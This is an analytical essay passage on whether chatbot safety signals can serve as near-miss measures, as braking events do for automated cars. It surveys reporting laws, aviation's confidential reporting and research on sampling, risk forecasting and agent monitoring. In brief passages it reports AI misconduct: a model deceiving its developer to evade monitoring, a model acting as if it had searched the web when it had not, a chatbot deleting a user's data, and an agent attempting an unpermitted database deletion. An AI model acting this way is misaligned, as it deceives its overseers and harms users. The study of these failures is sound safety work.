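Session length is therefore better as a reason to look more closely than as a measure of harm. A programmer may spend six hours with a chatbot for work, while someone else may spend six hours overnight discussing a conspiracy. The topic, the time of day and any sharp increase over the person's past use could help distinguish these cases. Compulsion is harder to observe, because it depends on whether the person wants to stop and can't. An operator could give Fang and colleagues' questionnaires to a sample of its heaviest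 users and see which patterns of use go with high scores.

Suggesting a break would do the programmer little harm. Ending the conversation or removing the chatbot is riskier, even for someone dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* also cites research in which dependent users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship.

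## What operators must report before harm occurs

Most of the signals described so far stay inside the company that records them. To learn whether hard braking tracks crashes, or whether classifier flags track injuries, an outside researcher needs counts of both the signal and the harm. The law requires companies to release far more about harm than about near-misses.

### The federal crash order

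In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If a robotaxi stops inches from a pedestrian, its operator does not have to report it. But a company must report a crash its car was involved in even if the car touched nothing, for example if it swerves and another driver hits a wall while avoiding it.

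Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a tow-away also triggers the five-day deadline, and companies report lesser crashes monthly. Damage below about $1,000 makes a crash reportable only if the automated car struck something or no other vehicle was involved. For example, a $300 scrape is not reportable if a van backs into a robotaxi.

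NHTSA intends to publish the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether a particular update made a fleet more dangerous.

NHTSA can also investigate events without a crash, as it did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, but only if it learns of them.

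In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA has since asked for three more years of crash reports. Consumer Reports supports the request in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* describes a broader scheme that would have included public reporting by companies that volunteered to take part. NHTSA has withdrawn that scheme, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

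### Hard braking in California

California now requires some companies to report events that cause no harm. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the change on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* requires companies to report each time an automated test vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher. The 5 m/s² threshold is close to the 0.5 g that the 100-Car study used as a guide to near-crashes, and well above the 3 m/s² in Google's braking data.

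Each report includes the type of object the software perceived, and the object's distance and closing speed when it triggered the braking, so the DMV can calculate the time-to-collision at that moment. Companies can also report that the software recognised no object, which could help expose needless braking. But an object the software never perceives triggers no report.

Companies must also report crashes and the miles each test car drives in autonomous mode. The DMV will therefore have the main data for a frequency test, but the braking reports cover only faster roads, while the mileage covers all public roads. Suppose two fleets each brake hard once per 1,000 miles on faster roads. If the first drives 80% of its miles there and the second only 20%, the first will appear to brake hard four times as often per mile.

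The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it narrowed the rule to avoid collecting reports of harmless manoeuvres that could mislead the public. It limited the rule to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. That limit makes sense if the main danger is to the driver behind, but the rule leaves out most residential streets, where a car may have to brake for a child.

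There is a bigger gap in reporting when a company moves from testing to commercial service. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*, a company applying for its first deployment permit must submit 12 months of braking events, but it has no regular duty to report its commercial fleet's braking afterwards. The minimum for most light vehicles is 50,000 test miles. At the 100-Car drivers' rate, that distance would contain about 19 near-crashes, which is enough for engineers to review individually but far too few to compare with crashes. The braking reports can therefore stop when a fleet is just starting to drive enough miles for that comparison.

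The braking rule is also very new, since it took effect 120 days after the regulations did. It requires companies to send their data to the DMV but does not require the DMV to publish it.

### Failures and violations in California

The same regulations ended California's disengagement reports, which depended heavily on the instructions that companies gave their safety drivers. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must report such a failure even if a simulation predicted that no crash would have followed.

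This removes many harmless takeovers, but someone still has to decide what counts as a malfunction. A company might record no system failure for the disengagements most worth studying, such as a takeover that prevented a crash after the software ran as designed but misjudged a cyclist's path.

California's DMV requires companies testing cars without a driver to report immobilisations, in which a car gets stuck in traffic and needs a person to move it. The DMV also asks whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. Commercial operators of driverless cars submit similar reports every quarter.

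Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because of the danger. Illegally passing a school bus would qualify even if no one was hurt, but only if an officer saw it.

### Monitoring in Britain and at the UN

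Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised automated vehicles and report on it each year. Regulators can act on a traffic violation whether or not it causes harm. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame.

The Act allows Britain to collect data on near-misses, but it does not itself set a braking threshold like California's and leaves much of the detail of companies' reports to later regulations. In 2025 the government was aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

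UN guidelines on automated driving address near-misses more clearly. They distinguish critical occurrences, such as crashes with injuries, from non-critical ones, which can include an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The guidelines do not bind companies. The UN has also drafted a global regulation on automated driving, and NHTSA invited comments on it in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the United States votes for such a regulation, it must consider adopting the text into its own law but need not adopt it.

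### Incidents and hazards in AI law

For chatbots, lawmakers have no equivalent of a braking threshold, and even the word "hazard" has a different meaning. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of human rights. An AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to such harm.

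The OECD's term "AI hazard" covers both near-misses and standing conditions. A model's tendency to invent drug doses is an AI hazard, and so is a single wrong dose that a pharmacist catches. A count of AI hazards would therefore combine two things that road-safety researchers distinguish. The definitions help governments compare records but don't require anyone to report.

The EU's AI Act creates reporting duties that apply mostly after harm. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will normally have up to 15 days to report such an incident to national authorities, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some other cases.

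A wrong dose that the pharmacist catches is not a serious incident, because no harm followed. But the provider of a high-risk system must also tell the authorities if it learns that the system presents a risk. A series of near-misses could reveal such a risk, so the Act can indirectly cover some of them. Most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents, also defined by harm, to the EU's AI Office.

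### Crisis referrals and deceptive models

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report giving the number of referrals they made in the previous calendar year and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office must publish data from these reports.

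A referral counts even if no one is injured, but it isn't a near-miss because, like a flag on a user's message, it doesn't show how well the chatbot answered. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users or conversations they have, so outsiders can't turn the number of referrals into a rate. One person can also receive many referrals, as OpenAI's account of the Raine case suggests.

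The number of referrals also depends on the threshold the operator chooses. SB 243 limits this choice by requiring operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but companies can still use different classifiers. A fall in referrals could mean that fewer users were in danger, that fewer people used the service, or that the system missed more users in danger.

SB 53, another Californian law that took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which take enormous amounts of computing power to train. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially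 greater risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 covers one kind of event before harm occurs, but not an ordinary chatbot's dangerous advice to one person. Neither law would normally cover a flag for planned violence, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

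The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of dangerous events to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the authorities about urgent dangers and add selected reports to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to penalise the people who send them, unless they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

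Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 for near-miss reporting of this kind in AI. Several companies may build chatbots on the same model or train them in similar ways, so a failure in one product may exist in others. If one company finds that its chatbot starts to confirm paranoid beliefs after long conversations, its competitors could test for the same fault before anyone is hurt. A confidential system would let the company warn them without being publicly named.

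Chatbot near-misses have no agreed definition. Aviation manages without a strict one because a trained pilot can usually recognise a dangerous event. A chatbot reporting scheme could start with conversations in which the user was clearly in danger and reviewers agree that the answer could have contributed to harm. Even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about which answers were acceptable, so companies would differ on which conversations to report. They could still learn about new failures, but their totals would be hard to compare.

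The volume of reports could also be overwhelming. Aviation's system receives roughly 100,000 a year. If each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week generated one report, 100,000 would arrive in about 14 hours. Most of those conversations are not near-misses, and companies needn't submit every example of a known failure. They could describe each new type of failure once, report the number of later cases, and send full accounts of only the most serious ones.

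Lawyers may object that every report creates evidence for a future lawsuit. The Raine family's complaint relies heavily on the number of flags on their son's messages. A law could keep the report out of court while leaving the original conversations and flags available to anyone with a legal right to them. Without that access, confidentiality would protect companies by denying evidence to people they had harmed.

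The comparison with aviation is weakest on incentives to report. A pilot who reports a mistake was in the same danger as the passengers and is personally protected from a penalty. A chatbot company faces no such danger and may have commercial reasons to stay silent. Letting employees report directly, with protection from retaliation, would make the system less dependent on the company's willingness to report.

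Compulsory reporting could also encourage companies to look less closely for near-misses. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 near-misses a month, but one operator's reviewers find 600 and the other's find 50. If the public sees only these totals, the more careful company looks twelve times as dangerous. Keeping companies' names confidential reduces this incentive, but a regulator could also have outside reviewers check a random sample of each company's conversations. This would expose poor detection, but it would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

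Automatic triggers make such neglect harder. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for a second on a fast road meets California's threshold whether or not an engineer considers the event important. But a developer could still limit braking to just below the threshold, which would create the same danger as in the shuttle example.

Voluntary reports cannot establish whether near-misses rise and fall with harm, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them. NASA warns against using the voluntary reports it collects to estimate how often an event occurs. Aviation has a separate programme for that kind of analysis, in which the non-profit MITRE combines airlines' flight data under confidentiality agreements. A similar body for chatbots would need random samples of conversations and data linking them to later outcomes, as well as companies' accounts of their worst cases.

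These regimes differ in how much they can reveal before anyone is hurt:

| Regime | Contents of reports | Who reports | Recipient | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash order | Crashes | Manufacturers and operators | NHTSA | Yes, including alleged injury or damage |
| California rules for test vehicles | Crashes, hard braking, system failures, immobilisations and miles | Companies with testing permits | California DMV | Only for crashes |
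| California rules for commercial vehicles | Crashes, immobilisations, some system failures, police notices and miles | Companies with deployment permits | California DMV | Only for crashes, but no regular braking reports |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Details left largely to regulations | Authorised companies | UK government | Not necessarily |
| UN guidelines on automated driving | Critical and non-critical occurrences | Manufacturers | National authorities | No, but the guidelines are not binding |
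| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents and known risks | Providers | National authorities | For incidents, harm or a breach of rights; for known risks, no |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Model developers | EU AI Office | Yes, or a breach of rights |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | Companion-chatbot operators | Office of Suicide Prevention | No |
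| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Frontier-model developers | Office of Emergency Services | Usually, but not for certain deceptive behaviour |
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary accounts of dangerous events | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff | NASA | No |

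## Whether chatbot signals work as near-misses do

A duty to report chatbot near-misses would achieve little if the signals behind the reports had no connection with harm. The argument that these signals can do the same job as near-misses on the road has four premises:

1. Serious harm is too rare, or comes to light too late, for an operator to count it directly.
2. The signals are frequent.
3. The signals share causes with the harm.
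4. The signals become more or less frequent as the harm does.

If all four are true, an operator can count signals instead of harm. A surrogate is useful when harm is rare and signals are frequent, but whether it is valid depends on the causal test (signals and harm share causes) and the frequency test (their frequencies match).

### Rare harm and frequent signals

Serious harm from chatbots is hard to count for a somewhat different reason than serious harm on the road. Road deaths are rare per mile, but the police record nearly all of them. Nobody keeps a comparable record for chatbots, so a harm could be fairly common and still go uncounted. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, says that learning how often chatbots contribute to such harm would take long-term studies of whole populations.

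Even a complete list of users who had died would not show the chatbot's effect on suicides. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users die by suicide at roughly the world rate, 10 in 100,000 a year, that is 80,000 deaths a year. The total would be the same whether the chatbot had no effect or its answers caused 400 deaths and prevented 400 others. After a crash, investigators can at least see which cars were involved.

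Chatbot signals are frequent in total, including ratings on a large service. But an operator needs many of those signals to reflect actual near-misses, and the earlier examples showed that most flags can be false alarms and most silent exits can follow successes.

### Shared causes

One way to check whether a signal and a harm share causes is to ask whether the signal would fall if the operator fixed the fault behind the harm. If ChatGPT got better at answering people who are thinking of suicide, flags on its answers should fall, as long as the classifier can recognise a bad answer. Flags on users' messages probably wouldn't fall, because most of the users' distress has other causes.

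User ratings should improve if a chatbot stops inventing dates, but they could get worse if it stops confirming delusions for users who welcomed the confirmation. Training a model on ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can weaken whatever connection there was between ratings and harm.

Some direct evidence supports the use of behavioural signals. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then look for anything the chatbot had done to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete data but didn't make clear whether it should clear certain cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that removed whole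 rows, without suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data.

A doubled violation rate is a modest connection. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Then only about a tenth of violations are in conversations where the mood worsened. Sheahan does not give the actual rates. Some of the violations were also trivial, such as ending message after message with the same offer of further help. A more serious one was found by luck, because the software mistook pleas in a message the user wanted help with for the user's own distress. The message begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams.

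### Matching frequencies

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often any of these signals occurs with how often chatbots cause serious harm. The nearest evidence concerns milder outcomes. In Anthropic's disempowerment study, thumbs-up ratings rose with the potential for disempowerment, whereas a drop in ratings would have been a useful warning. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, longer use was associated with more loneliness, as it should be if long use is a warning sign, but the experiment included no very heavy users.

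| Premise | Classifier flags | Ratings | Behavioural signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm is too rare or too late to count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The signals are frequent | Yes, but many may be false alarms | Yes in total, but users rate few dangerous answers | Yes |
| They share causes with the harm | Flags on answers can; flags on users' messages mostly reflect the user's situation | Only for errors that users notice and dislike | Weakly, for failures that upset the user |
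| Their frequency tracks the harm | Unknown | Unknown for injuries; wrong direction for disempowerment | Unknown for injuries; longer use goes with loneliness |
| They can stand in for the harm | Not shown | Not shown, and doubtful for harms that users welcome | Not shown |

### Harm away from the screen

Even if more research fills in the unknowns, a conversation may not be the kind of event that can have a near-miss. When two cars are 15 metres apart and closing at 10 m/s, physics determines much of what happens in the next 1.5 seconds. A person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot may ignore it, ask a friend about it, or act on it weeks later. Any injury depends on that person's choices and circumstances, and no record connects it to the answer.

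Users may come to harm even when no single chatbot answer is bad. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, a minority of users seem to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, while others lose sleep or withdraw from people although nothing in the conversation is overtly unsafe. A reviewer who judged each message separately might correctly pass all of them.

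Doctors who know the patient can struggle to say what part a chatbot played. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, says that existing reports of "AI-associated psychosis" cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Some patients also don't tell their doctors what they told the chatbot. In the case report, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

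The comparison can still hold even though harm from chatbots depends partly on people's choices. Road crashes also have several causes, and whether a near-crash becomes a crash can depend on whether a driver looks up from a phone. A surrogate needs a stable ratio of near-misses to harm, which is possible when individual choices are unpredictable but their average is steady. If 1 in 500 people who receive a wrong dose from a chatbot go on to take it and fall ill, an operator can predict the number of illnesses without predicting what any one user will do. But nobody knows whether the figure is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, or whether it would stay the same after the next update, and finding out would require outcome linkage.

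Some harms happen in the chatbot's answer itself, so counting them doesn't require a ratio of near-misses to harms. If a chatbot sends a sexual message to a child, or shows one user another's medical details, the harm has happened by the time someone reads the answer. An operator can count these answers as harm if it can detect them. It can't count suicides, violence or medical injuries this way, because they all need a further step outside the conversation.

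### Attempts at outcome linkage

The simplest way to learn what happened to users is to ask them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, about their well-being and collected chat histories from 237 of them, totaling 464,687 messages. The chat histories can be compared with the survey answers, but a single survey can't show whether the chatbot changed users' well-being or whether unhappy people used it differently. About four in five kept their histories private despite the offer of an extra $20, and those with the most alarming conversations may be the least willing to share them.

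Following people over time gives better evidence, but many drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) responded. It reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who drops out and adjusts the results accordingly. This may work well for people who lost interest in surveys, but it can do little to account for those who dropped out because they were in hospital if nobody like them returned.

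Operators could put the questions inside the product. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. The users answered short questions in the app about topics such as sleep and relationships, at the start and in the fourth week, and the researchers tested whether changes in the answers were associated with how people used the chatbot. One question measured grandiosity, an inflated view of oneself, which might give early warning of a chatbot that flatters people into delusions. The study had no comparison group, and three of its four authors list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

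All these samples are too small to study the worst outcomes. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm each year, researchers would have to follow a million users for a year to observe about 100 cases.

Starting from the harm and working backwards takes far fewer people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gathered usable chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Journalists had already investigated some of the cases, and their reporting corroborated the events in the logs. Like the lawsuits over flagged users, such logs can show which signals came before the harm, but not how often the same signals occur without harm following.

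Researchers could fix this by adding similar users who came to no harm, as Guo and colleagues did when they compared crashes with moments of ordinary driving. Suppose they found frequent self-harm flags in the logs of 60 of 100 harmed users and 10 of 100 unharmed users. If one user in 10,000 comes to harm, a user with frequent flags would have about a one in 1,700 chance of harm. That risk, six times the average, would be enough to justify offering help but a poor reason to send the police.

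Clinics are an obvious place to find such cases, but they have only begun to ask patients about chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, notes that there were hardly any estimates of how many patients use chatbots for their mental health. The case report on psychosis recommends that doctors ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and what for. If doctors recorded the answers and patients consented, an independent body could match health records with an operator's flags without showing the records to the operator or the conversations to the doctors.

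Researchers can also use simulated conversations instead of real cases. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that conversations which last for months and include a crisis are hard to collect, and that studying them puts vulnerable people at risk, so it simulates them from the donated chat logs of 22 users and measures the chatbot's replies against clinical standards. This is a sensible way to test replies, but researchers can't track what happens to simulated users afterwards.

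None of these studies shows how many of the harms would have happened without the chatbot, but a large randomised experiment could. If an operator gave 50 million people one version and 50 million another for a year, and one in 10,000 needed hospital treatment for self-harm, each group would have about 5,000 cases. A 10% difference between the versions would then be clear, even though nobody could say which cases the chatbot had caused. The experiment would need hospital data on an enormous number of people, and it would be indefensible if the operator already suspected that one version was more dangerous.

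### Sampling the same prompt again

Even without data on outcomes, an operator can measure how close a chatbot came to giving a harmful answer. This is the nearest counterpart to time-to-collision (TTC). A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. The operator can run the prompt many times and count the harmful answers. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the user got a harmless one, the exchange was a near-miss. If users send that prompt 10,000 times a day, they will receive about ten harmful answers daily.

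An operator can rerun the same model on the same conversation many times, which is an advantage over time-to-collision (TTC). Nobody can send the same two cars into the same junction a thousand times, so TTC relies on an assumption about what the drivers would have done. If none of the reruns produces a harmful answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the chance of one. A hundred good answers in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance is below about 3%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 good answers in a row.

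In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The increase was smaller for Olmo-3-7B, from 0.3% to 17.9%.

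Another model labeled which answers were harmful. If it wrongly labeled just one good answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would have at least one such false alarm after 10,000 attempts each. The estimated chance of a harmful answer to each request is a safer measure than the share of requests that ever received one, because a few false alarms barely change the estimate unless the true chance is tiny.

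Models with similar scores on a conventional safety test can also have quite different failure rates when they answer the same prompts repeatedly, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found. But the failures included gibberish, which is usually a quality problem rather than a near-miss.

Sampling each prompt thousands of times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives an answer *x* with probability *q(x)* and the normal model gives it with probability *p(x)*, the estimate from *k* answers is:

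chance of a harmful answer = (1 ÷ k) × the sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over the harmful answers

An answer that is 50 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as one-fiftieth of a harmful answer. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial chatbots.

The chance of a harmful answer also depended on a prompt's exact wording, often changing by several orders of magnitude when another model rephrased the request without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of 25 versions. A near-miss with one wording may therefore be far more dangerous than it looks if the next user asks the same question slightly differently,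 so an operator should sample rewordings of a prompt as well as repetitions.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A chatbot receives vastly more prompts after its release than anyone can test beforehand, and the most dangerous ones may not be in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky the worst of them will be. They use extreme value theory, as road researchers do when they estimate crashes from conflicts. The method has four steps:

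1. Estimate the chance *p* that each test prompt produces a harmful answer.
2. Convert each chance to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score there back to a probability.

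Suppose the riskiest prompt in a set of 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest prompt |
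|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Testing 1,000 such prompts once each would probably produce no harmful answers, yet the forecast is that a release with 100,000 prompts will include one that gets a harmful answer one time in 60. Using a straight line amounts to setting the shape parameter ξ to 0 in the road researchers' formula. This avoids the huge swings that come from estimating ξ, but it assumes that ξ is already known.

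Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 10,000 prompts has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

To measure the method's accuracy, the researchers had a model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

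These figures don't show how far off some forecasts were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the tests also measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out answers that give the same instructions in other words. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku searched complete answers for a telltale keyword. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the keyword would appear in more than half of the answers to the worst prompt.

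The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who want dangerous information may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues report that their own forecasts were accurate on reworded requests, but they split the rewordings at random into one group for making the forecast and another for checking it. Most requests would therefore have had rewordings in both groups, which makes the test easy.

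Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results from a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real WildChat prompts labelled toxic and measured the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. They give two reasons why this can happen. Risk can rise faster than linearly, and the test set can lack a rare kind of prompt that turns up after release. In one of their experiments, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a release with 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Road researchers have the same difficulty when they extrapolate from drivers who braked late to drivers who were asleep.

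Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. But a model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. When they trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They solved this by ignoring any training signal that increased a prompt's risk. A company that adopted the method would still need to check safety separately, because the forecast can be accurate even when the risk is high.

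### Replaying real conversations

An operator with access to past conversations has less need to invent prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI cuts real conversations off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next answer. Another model checks the answers for known types of misbehaviour (20 in the main test). After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with their forecasts. This properly tests forecasts of how often the model gives bad answers, but it doesn't measure harm.

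Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, the method predicted the direction of change well. Where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests that use deliberately difficult prompts. The method was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

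Few people outside OpenAI can check such results because, as the company acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't see real users' conversations. The researchers also tried using public WildChat conversations instead, and the forecasts were weaker but still useful.

An operator could combine replay with repeated sampling. Running each of the 5,095 flagged messages from the earlier example 1,000 times would take about 5 million answers, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. It would pick out the conversations that had gone well by luck, and adding up the chances would give the number of harmful answers to expect. The number of injuries still depends on what people do with those answers:

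expected injuries = conversations × chance of a harmful answer × chance that a harmful answer leads to injury

Repeated sampling can measure the chance of a harmful answer but not the chance that one leads to injury. A new version that gives half as many harmful answers could cause more injuries if users find those answers three times as convincing. Sampling the next answer also misses harm that builds over weeks, because a different answer today would change what the user writes tomorrow. Angell and colleagues note that extending their method to longer conversations would require a model of how users respond.

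### Chatbots that act through tools

The comparison with driving is closer when a chatbot can take actions itself, such as running commands on a computer or sending emails. Suppose a chatbot tries to delete a customer database and the system refuses because the chatbot lacks permission. The action log records the command and the refusal. This is a near-miss much like one on the road, because the damage would have followed within seconds and didn't depend on anyone's later decision.

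Linking signals to outcomes is also easier, since the same company often holds both the log of the command and the record of the damage. It could count blocked and completed deletions per million tasks and check whether the two rates rise and fall together. Some of the monitoring already exists. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI reviews tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents its staff use and flags actions that depart from what the user intended.

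The number of blocked attempts depends on the barriers as well as on the chatbot. If the company gives its chatbot permission to delete databases, attempts to do so succeed instead of being logged as blocked. Permitted mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong customer, aren't blocked either. Operators also can't repeat a dangerous command thousands of times on a live system to see how often it goes wrong, so they need to test the chatbot on a realistic copy. And if the chatbot sends an email that upsets someone, the log again doesn't record what the recipient does next.
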